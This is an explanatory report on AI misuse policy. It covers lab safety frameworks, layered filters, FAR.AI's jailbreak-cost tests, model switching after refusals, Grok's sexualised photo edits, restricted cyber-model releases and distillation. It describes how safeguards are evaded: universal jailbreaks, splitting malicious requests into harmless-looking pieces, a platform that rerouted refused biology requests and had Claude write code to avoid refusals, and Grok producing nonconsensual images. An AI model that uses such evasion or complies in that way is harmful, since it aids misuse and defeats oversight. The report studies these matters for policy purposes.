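None of the twelve developers with published frameworks on METR's list is Chinese, though the list includes companies from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Canada. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, confirms that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have published no safety framework. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu.ai.

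The three companies publish some information about safety. Alibaba Cloud reports more than the other two about its models' tendency to act against their developers' wishes, and it divides safety work between the team behind its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. Z.ai has arrangements for responding to incidents and was the only one to answer the institute's questionnaire. But none of the three has published a threshold, so outsiders can't tell which abilities would lead them to add safeguards. The institute found the same problem at Mistral AI in France.

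The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected public documents, benchmark results and questionnaire answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. Each expert could decide how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

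Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The grade for safety frameworks is a better guide to biological and cyber restrictions than the overall grade, which also reflects matters like whistleblower protection, military contracts and the watermarking of AI-generated content. Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and SpaceXAI a D, while DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D− without having a framework, largely because the panel gave them credit for the regulations they work under in China. SpaceXAI's grade predates the framework that took effect on 30 June.

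The panel's complaints match the texts fairly well. It wanted Anthropic to replace its verbal thresholds with numbers, and OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling the Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. It found that SpaceXAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision.

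### How filters work in layers, and what they cost

A threshold doesn't prevent misuse by itself, so once a model crosses it, the lab has to build a way to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, usually a set of filters. Anthropic's 2024 plan explains why a lab needs several layers.

The checks that run during a conversation must be fast because a user is waiting. This limits how much computing each one can use, and so how thorough it can be. Slower checks run afterwards and can be more thorough, but by then the answer may already have reached the user. They are mainly useful for improving the fast checks. Under the plan, Anthropic uses the slower checks' findings to retrain the fast ones, so that the same trick is less likely to work again. If staff can't fix a weakness right away, they can change the model's standing instructions in the meantime, and human reviewers handle the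 hard cases.

If three layers each miss one dangerous request in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, one dangerous request in a thousand gets past all three. But a disguise that fools one classifier will often fool another with similar training, so the true figure will be higher. Layers help most when they work in different ways, for example when one reads the question, another reads the answer and a third looks at the account's behaviour over several weeks.

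Cost also affects the design. If a cheap model checks a million harmless conversations a day and wrongly flags 2% of them, it produces 20,000 false alarms, far more than a small team can read. A stronger model that checks only those 20,000 and clears 99% of them leaves 200 for the team.

False refusals are hard to avoid because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a lab's filters trigger in 4% of sessions, which fits what Anthropic reported for Fable 5. Suppose also that one session in 10,000 involves a real attempt to cause serious harm, an invented figure that may well be too high. The filters would then flag 400 of every 10,000 sessions, and even if they caught the dangerous one, the other 399 would be false alarms.

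A lab can reduce this number by narrowing its filters. In its December 2025 framework, SpaceXAI aimed its biological filters at particular steps towards a weapon, such as getting round controls on the sale of dangerous materials or working with viruses that infect animals, which spares most biologists. But vaccine developers also work with such viruses, and a topic filter can't distinguish them from an attacker who asks the same question. The lab then has to find out who is asking, and SpaceXAI's framework allowed it to exempt trusted users it had vetted. The framework also allowed the model to answer when the information was easy to find online.

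Filters with the same name can differ greatly in practice, as Anthropic's biology filters did before and after it loosened them. One lab may stop nearly every dangerous request and accept many complaints from scientists, while another lets more dangerous requests through to get fewer complaints. Both can truthfully report that they filter dangerous biology.

### What it cost to defeat four models' safeguards

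Only testing can show how much protection the filters give. FAR.AI, a Berkeley AI safety research nonprofit, attacked four leading models under identical conditions and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* on 29 July 2026. The hundredfold difference in cost mentioned earlier comes from these results.

RefusalBench sent each model plain requests, whereas FAR.AI tried to get past the safeguards. It sent the models several hundred thousand prompts, using an automated toolkit that drew on known kinds of jailbreak. It was looking for "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area such as biology or cyberattacks. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find one.

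Finding a jailbreak that worked in every area tested cost 58 dollars for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost 24 dollars. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, finding a jailbreak cost less than 300 dollars. The testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for these two models. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by this method would cost more than 14,000 dollars, at least 240 times the 58 dollars for Grok.

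The result is hard to reconcile with SpaceXAI's old criterion of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. A model could meet that criterion when people ask directly and still answer more than 15 in 20 when someone uses a jailbreak. Would-be attackers have good reason to use jailbreaks, especially since FAR.AI reported that a quick web search turns up the components of some that worked.

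FAR.AI says it ran a representative set of attacks rather than every known one, and deliberately held some back, so the clean results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not show that either model is secure. The dollar figures measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak with FAR.AI's toolkit, and are not market prices. Someone who downloads a finished jailbreak from a forum might pay nothing.

The estimates also assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold, so a skilled attacker could probably pay less than these estimates. The estimates could also be too low, because they don't include the risk that a lab monitoring accounts will ban somebody who sends thousands of suspicious prompts.

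As with RefusalBench, the results don't show how much the answers would help a novice in a laboratory. They also cover only the models of July 2026. Anthropic had moved on to Fable 5.2 by November, and FAR.AI planned to update the leaderboard as new models came out. The ranking of the four labs may not last, because one new filter could completely change a model's position. But the test shows that models on sale at the same time, from companies that had all published safety frameworks, differed greatly in how well they resisted the same attacks.

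### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI argues that this wide gap exists mostly because some labs have chosen not to protect their models, rather than because they don't know how. Every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and for every class, some developer already runs a defence on a model in public use. Such defences already work together at scale in Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI turned this argument into a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*, a list of attacks that any frontier model should withstand. The list includes an attack only if another developer has already deployed a defence against it, so no lab can object that a requirement is impossible to meet. A model that falls short has a weakness that competitors have already dealt with, though a model that meets the standard may still be insecure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI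 systems, or use it to decide which models most need testing.

The argument is strongest for a company like Google, which has as much money and talent as any lab in the test. It's weaker for a small developer. According to FAR.AI, the best safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, and a small developer working from a published description of a defence would still need the staff and data to run it. The argument hardly applies to open-weight models, since users can run them without the filters.

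A lab that chooses weaker filters isn't necessarily negligent. Stronger filters block more harmless work, and the lab might sincerely believe that its model adds too little danger to justify this. That defence would be easier to accept if the lab published its threshold and the evidence that its model fell below it. SpaceXAI's current framework has no such threshold.

### Policies compared with working safeguards

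For the four labs that FAR.AI tested, the institute's grade for the safety framework can be compared with the cost of defeating the safeguards.

| Lab and model | Grade for framework | Cost to find a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | B− | None found, estimated above 14,000 dollars |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | C+ | None found, estimated above 14,000 dollars |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | C | Under 300 dollars |
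| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.5 | D | 58 dollars |

The two labs with the better frameworks also had the safeguards that held. With only four labs this could be a coincidence, although a company that writes a careful policy may also build careful filters. The grades don't show how large the gap between safeguards is, however. OpenAI's and Google's grades are one step apart, but GPT-5.6 Sol was at least 46 times as expensive to defeat as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

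A low cost doesn't prove that Google broke its own rules. Its framework requires safeguards against misuse only once a model reaches one of the dangerous levels, so weak safeguards would be consistent with the policy if Google judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached any of them. The labs would then disagree about how dangerous today's models are, which is harder to settle than a disagreement about filters. By contrast, Anthropic's cybersecurity filters withstood every attack in the test, even though no threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy required them.

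For the misuse argument, labs' working safeguards matter more than their policies, because an attacker faces only the safeguards. These safeguards differ greatly between labs, and the four models in FAR.AI's test probably don't cover the full range, since all four came from American companies with published frameworks. Mistral Large 3 refused almost none of the plain requests in RefusalBench, so for many requests, defeating its safeguards would take almost no effort.

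## Whether people refused by one model turn to another

People refused by one model can give up, reword the request or try another model. The misuse argument depends on how many try another model. No lab has published that figure, so the evidence has to come from cases that labs have investigated, one episode in which a popular tool was far laxer than its rivals, and research on what people do when something blocks a crime or a suicide attempt.

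### What switching takes

Casual users ask whichever chatbot they already have open, often on impulse. A single refusal doesn't show them that models differ in what they refuse, so to switch they have to realise this and then find out which model is laxer. Many chatbots have free versions, and switching would take only a few minutes, but many users probably stop anyway because they never wanted what they asked for very much.

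Persistent amateurs will spend evenings looking for a model that will help them. They read forums, open accounts with several companies and perhaps download an open-weight model, which takes some technical skill and either a powerful graphics card or a few dollars an hour to rent one. Some buy access from unofficial resellers, which is risky. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a group that advertised and sold cheap access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model, while its software stole their login details. Amateurs also have trouble judging a laxer model's answers, since anyone who could spot the mistakes would have needed less help.

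Organised groups can test several models on the same tasks and use the best one for each. This takes staff time at first, but once they have software that picks a model for every request, switching again takes almost no effort. They need to know both how often each model refuses and how well it does the work.

### Refused requests that went elsewhere

The clearest example of an organised switch comes from Anthropic. In May 2026, one of its classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, focusing on how it spreads and evades the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

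Anthropic traced the request to a platform that let dozens of life scientists use AI models in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developers knew that Claude's refusals bothered their customers, so they built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the other labs affected, but the operator returned within days. The developers then changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models. They also added a test that failed if Claude received a request it would normally reject. Claude wrote much of this code, because the developers described the job as reducing needless refusals.

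In this case refusals caused switching, and the scientists didn't have to compare models because the developers did it for all of them. The case doesn't show how much the competitor's answers helped. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm.

Another researcher in the report was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two weaker Anthropic models that had lighter safeguards, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical and much less useful than a stronger model's would have been. So even when people turn to another model after a refusal, they can get less useful help if that model is less capable.

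Sometimes a project goes ahead after a refusal with no clear sign that the user turned to another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked in mid-October 2025 for a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on a campaign that was clearly the same one. OpenAI found matching posts online, but hardly anyone had looked at them. By late November, no video on one linked YouTube channel had more than four views.

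The user's other reports mentioned experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen models on local computers, so one of those models may have helped with the plan. But the officials could also have finished it without a chatbot.

### Several models without a refusal

Many of the people in these reports use more than one model, often to do different jobs rather than to get around refusals. A Chinese app studio in Anthropic's report ran more than 20 dating apps full of fake personas. It used Claude to write about 2.36 million of the personas' messages in two weeks, a small model from another provider to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to edit pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation called "Stop News" that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators.

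Bans provide somewhat better evidence of switching. In 2024, OpenAI shut down an influence operation it named "A2Z", and the next year Anthropic exposed an operation that OpenAI linked to the same actor. OpenAI called this a striking illustration of how such actors "can hop between models". The actor may have moved to Claude after the ban, which would fit the order of events, but it may also have been using Claude all along. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) took the overlap as a sign that the actor was using both companies' models.

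By warning each other, labs can make it harder for people who misuse one model to move to another. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on ChatGPT led Anthropic to an account in Kenya that was producing fake grassroots tweets in batches of 50.

### Refused users who stay

Rewording a request is usually quicker than changing models, and a user who succeeds by rewording doesn't need a less restrictive model. The labs' reports contain more examples of rewording than of switching. According to OpenAI, when ChatGPT refused to write malware for a Russian-speaking developer, the developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code instead and probably assembled them elsewhere. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, but Anthropic found that its safeguards worked less well when the user split the work into small web-development tasks.

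Some people who misuse AI go to considerable trouble to reach a strict model. Two Chinese influence campaigns used ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location, although Chinese models were available to them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes the irony and says the company doesn't know why they did it. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers who use automated sign-ups and specialised software to get anonymous access to premium models. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model.

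The most likely explanation is that these people want the most capable model they can get, and would rather evade its safeguards than use a weaker model. If so, strict labs' safeguards matter more than the misuse argument suggests, at least while less restricted models are clearly worse.

A misuser can also combine a hosted model with local ones. A consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so it kept running after Anthropic banned the consultant and ended Claude's help with the design.

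### What the labs cannot see

All of these cases come from labs monitoring their own users. A lab can see when a refused person stays or comes back, but it can't tell whether someone who leaves has given up or switched to a rival. Anthropic could see how the chikungunya platform rerouted requests only because the developers were using Claude to build it.

*Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya on Anthropic's study of 832 accounts, points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. In a possible example, Google found that criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw in a popular system administration tool. Google did not believe they had used Gemini and did not identify the model, so we can't tell whether a stricter model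 had refused them first.

The labs also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, and any lab benefits commercially from stories in which its model refused and a rival's didn't. The reports are good evidence that organised groups sometimes switch models, but not of how often they do, and they rarely cover casual users.

### Grok's image edits

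Casual users played a much larger part in altering photos of women on the social network X in the winter of 2025 to 2026. In late December X made it easy to edit pictures with SpaceXAI's chatbot, Grok. Anyone could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly, so women found these pictures under their own posts.

The New York Times estimated in January 2026 that Grok's account had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 1.8 million of them sexualised images of women. It had posted about 310,000 images in total in the previous nine days. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Grok's owner, Elon Musk, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

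The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over eleven days. It estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised and did not check which images were edits of real photos, so its figure is not a count of victims.

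Other large providers were stricter. When Reuters reporters gave several chatbots the same or nearly the same requests, Grok usually complied, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all declined. But Wired had reported earlier, in December, that people were sharing tips for getting Gemini and ChatGPT to make bikini edits.

The published figures for Grok count images, so they don't show how many people made them or whether other models had refused those people first. A comparison with specialised "nudifying" websites gives a hint. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour from Grok over one day in early January. The five other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour, Bloomberg reported. Those sites had been available all along to anyone willing to search for them. Most people who made these images with Grok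 therefore probably used it because it was free and already in front of them, not because stricter models had turned them away.

This makes the lax policy more harmful than the misuse argument implies. In that argument, people seek out the weakest safeguards, but here a very large number of people already used the product that had them. The strict labs' refusals could do little to reduce that harm, even if none of the users they refused switched.

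Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. California's attorney general did the same on 14 January, and the European Commission on 26 January.

On 8 January X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, and the number of images fell significantly, according to the New York Times. A modest fee apparently put many people off. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

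The safeguards still often failed. After the announcement, Reuters reporters gave Grok photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often warning that the person in the photo had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round later that month.

Public anger and the threat of penalties pushed the laxest provider towards its stricter rivals, at least in its stated policy. That depended on the harm being easy to see, because the images were public and the women in them could recognise themselves and complain. If a model helps someone plan a cyberattack or work on a pathogen, the conversation is private and there may be no victim to complain until the attack happens. The correction also came after millions of images had been generated, and a similar delay would be too late for misuse that could be catastrophic the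 first time it succeeds.

### What happens when something blocks a crime or a suicide

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades because critics often object that locks, cameras and street lighting only move crime elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder to commit in a particular setting. Researchers had looked for displacement, for instance to another place, time or target, in 574 observations and found some in 26% of them. In 27% they found the opposite, called a diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell where the measure did not apply.

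Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the crime prevented in the protected area with any increase nearby. When crime did move, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction, so the measure was still worthwhile. The 26% is the share of observations that showed any displacement, not the share of offenders who went elsewhere.

Diffusion could happen with AI too. A burglar who hears about new cameras but doesn't know which streets have them may avoid the whole district. Likewise, someone whose request ChatGPT refuses may assume that every chatbot would refuse it, and not try another.

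The history of suicide in Britain gives a more surprising example. Household gas once contained a lot of carbon monoxide, which is poisonous, and in the early 1960s it was the means used in more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales. The gas industry gradually switched to less toxic supplies and then to natural gas, for reasons unrelated to suicide. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, compared the figures before and after:

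| England and Wales | 1963 | 1975 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicides by domestic gas | 2,368 | 23 |
| Suicides by other means | 3,346 | 3,670 |
| All suicides | 5,714 | 3,693 |

Gas suicides fell by 2,345 a year, while suicides by other means rose by 324. Even if the whole rise came from people who would otherwise have used gas, only about one in seven switched. The calculation is rough because other influences on suicide also changed over those twelve years. But suicide was rising in most other European countries at the time, so a general improvement probably doesn't explain the fall.

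When one means of suicide was restricted, most people did not turn to another, though nearly everybody had other means available. A suicidal crisis often passes, so an obstacle that causes a delay can save a life. Similarly, someone who is refused a chatbot's help with revenge late at night may have calmed down by the morning.

### How far the comparison carries over

A chatbot user can switch models just by opening another tab, while a burglar who moves to a new district has to learn its streets and risk being noticed. Displacement should therefore be more common with AI than in Guerette and Bowers's evaluations, although the British figures suggest that people don't always take an easy alternative.

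The gas case also differs from a single lab's refusals because the gas changed in every home, as if all labs had adopted the same restriction together. A closer parallel would be one town converting its supply while its neighbours kept the old one. Most of the crime-prevention measures were local in this way, so they are the better comparison for a single strict lab.

Motives also differ in how long they last. An impulse may fade overnight, but a spy agency or a fraud business will still want the same thing next week. The chikungunya platform's operator came back within days of a ban, which suggests their interest wasn't fading.

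These differences matter most when only a few people can do serious harm. In a hypothetical example, a strict model refuses 900 casual users, 90 persistent amateurs and 10 members of organised groups. If 5% of the casual users, half of the amateurs and all of the organised users go to a laxer model that can help them, 100 of the 1,000 people switch (45 + 45 + 10), or 10%.

The refusals have stopped 90% of the 1,000 users from making and sharing a humiliating picture, which any of them could do, but they have stopped nobody from carrying out an attack that only the ten organised users could manage. A study that measured the average rate of displacement would report 10% for both harms. The crime-prevention studies have this weakness because they mostly count common offences, so a handful of exceptional offenders would barely affect the totals.

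The 5% for casual users could also rise if ordinary apps start to pass each refused request to the next model automatically, as the chikungunya platform did. The 900 casual users would then switch as reliably as the ten organised ones, without doing anything differently.

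## What restricted release achieves when rivals catch up

If a strict model refuses someone, they need another model that can do the job. When only one lab's model has a dangerous ability, that lab's policy determines who can use it, however lax other labs are. The amount of protection depends on how long the lab keeps its lead, which we can estimate fairly well from the cyber models of 2026.

### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview

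On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a long technical report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, but did not put the model on sale. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it had never before published a system card without putting the model on sale. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, calls Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is a program or technique that uses a software flaw to attack a system.

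Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. The aim, according to its *Project Glasswing*, was to give defenders of critical software a head start. Early partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and CrowdStrike. At a congressional hearing on 4 June, Representative Andy Ogles put the total at roughly 50 large companies (Hendrix 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Anthropic also extended the project to about 150 new organisations (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

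Another closed model caught up within weeks. On 30 April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* ranks GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI has observed. By 23 June a special version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was beating Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

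The protection continued because OpenAI restricted its model too, so attackers faced safeguards on both. Claw Times describes three levels of access. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with the standard safeguards, verified defenders got a version that blocked less security work, and those protecting critical infrastructure could apply for GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive. A limited release loses much of its effect only when an equally capable model comes out without comparable restrictions.

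### The US government steps in

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme under which labs would show the government powerful new models up to 30 days before a broad release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national, as Fortune (2026) reported. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it therefore had to disable both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

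A jailbreak triggered the suspension. 9to5Mac relayed a report that another company had told officials it could get past Mythos's safeguards. *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account, in which the jailbreak was a narrow trick that revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also reveal. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools, including rivals' models. If Anthropic was right, taking the models offline did little to hinder attackers but deprived the defenders using Mythos 5 of their best tool.

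The controls lasted 18 days, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Anthropic also brought Mythos 5 back for a set of American organisations.

Meanwhile, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first request of its kind. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's launch statement, quoted in Fortune (2026), confirms that it started with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request.

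OpenAI agreed but objected that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). In August, a group of senators argued in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that unpredictable limits on American models give customers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight ones, which the US government can't switch off.

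### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released such a model, Kimi K3, on 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 came back. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In blind comparisons, developers preferred K3 to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

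On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model" (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). He also accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation and of acquiring restricted Nvidia hardware in Thailand (Quartz, 2026).

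China's Ministry of Commerce denied the charge that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and argued that distillation is common in both countries, in a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

Neither statement settles whether Moonshot copied Fable 5. Anthropic had made similar accusations in February, when it said that Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax had together held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fake accounts, according to *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. But Moonshot had little time to copy Fable 5 in particular. Anthropic launched it in June, withdrew it on the 12th and restored it on 1 July, so the public had it for less than a month in all before K3 appeared. Any copying probably affected only the later stages of K3's training.

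AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested K3's cyber skills, and CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The best models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did.

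K3 was well behind, but it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. At that rate, if attempts are independent, an attacker who ran it ten times against a similar network would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. However, the simulation had no defenders, and a real company might notice the early attempts.

The comparison also understates what K3 offered an attacker. The two institutes switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the filters on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. An attacker could therefore get more practical help from K3 than from a stronger model that kept refusing.

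### How distillation leaves the safeguards behind

To distil a model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions and tasks, often through many accounts, and stores the answers. The developer then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The new model learns whatever skill the answers display, but it doesn't inherit the original lab's filters. It might learn to refuse some requests if the stored answers include refusals, but the developer can delete those before training.

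It is less certain how much ability distillation preserves. According to a White House memo of 23 April, distilled copies do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cyber skills of the Chinese model GLM-5.1. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak results on exploits. If Moonshot did use Fable 5, a plausible mechanism is that Fable 5 passes flagged cyber requests to the older, weaker Opus 4.8, so Moonshot would have collected Opus 4.8's answers to those requests. The filters would then have protected against copying as well as direct misuse.

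Limited release offers stronger protection, since a developer can't collect answers from a model it can't reach. But Just Security points out that if several American labs have comparable models, access to any one of them could be enough. Suppose labs A and B reach a new ability at the same time and open it to the public after a and b months. Copying takes c months from the first public release, and an open-weight developer working without copying would need s months. The ability then becomes available without safeguards after

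T = min(a + c, b + c, s)

months. Take c = 3 and s = 9, which are invented numbers. If lab A opens its model at once, T is 3. If A waits a year but B waits only two months, T is 5. Lab A has gained two months for the public, and the other ten months of its restraint have no effect on T. If both labs wait at least six months, T is 9. Here the less patient lab sets the date for everyone, even if its own filters work perfectly against people who want to attack something. Agreeing on a joint delay could get the labs into trouble under antitrust law.

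### How far behind the open-weight models are

The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks of security checks. It also planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users at first, KrASIA reported. The company then released the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic.

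By then less than five months had passed since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, too, could build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, but CAISI similarly found that the safeguards on K3, another open-weight model, did not block attacks.

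GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but was far behind at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0%), according to the scores in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A single number for the lag hides this difference, and exploitation is what matters to an attacker.

AISI's estimate of the lag is the best documented. AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks, from exercises for a technically minded beginner to problems for people with ten years' experience, and allowed five attempts at each. It then found the earlier closed model with about the same success rate and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed like two closed models from February, a lag of four months. On the longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven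 months. AISI trusts the short-task result more because it has many more short tasks.

Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, gave a much looser estimate at the June hearing. He compared American models with foreign ones, whether open or closed, and hedged the numbers with "let's say" and "something like that". His written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole 2026), gives no figure. Two other estimates concern particular models. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* compares models by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that the models complete half the time. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI.

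| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, models of January to September 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tests | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, models of mid-2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Meserole's spoken estimate, June 2026 | Foreign and American models | 4 to 6 months, once 12 to 18 |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 and closed models, length of cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
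| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The figures agree more closely than their methods would suggest, and none is above seven months for 2026. They don't show that the lag is still shrinking. In AISI's mid-2026 result, open models matched closed ones from before the April jump, and AISI warned that it could not predict whether open models would repeat that jump. Barry later measured a slightly longer lag, perhaps because open models needed more time to make that jump or because the test was different.

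Closed models keep improving, so the problem doesn't end after a lag of about half a year. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated attack AISI had built. At any moment, some abilities exist only in closed models, and the policies of a few labs determine who can use them, though each ability stays exclusive to those models for only a few months.

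### What defenders did with the months

Delay has some value even if nobody uses the time to prepare, since attackers lack the ability in the meantime. But the main argument for one lab restricting its model alone is that defenders who get the model first can find and repair the flaws that attackers would later find with a similar one. The best-shot rule applies here, because one repair protects everyone.

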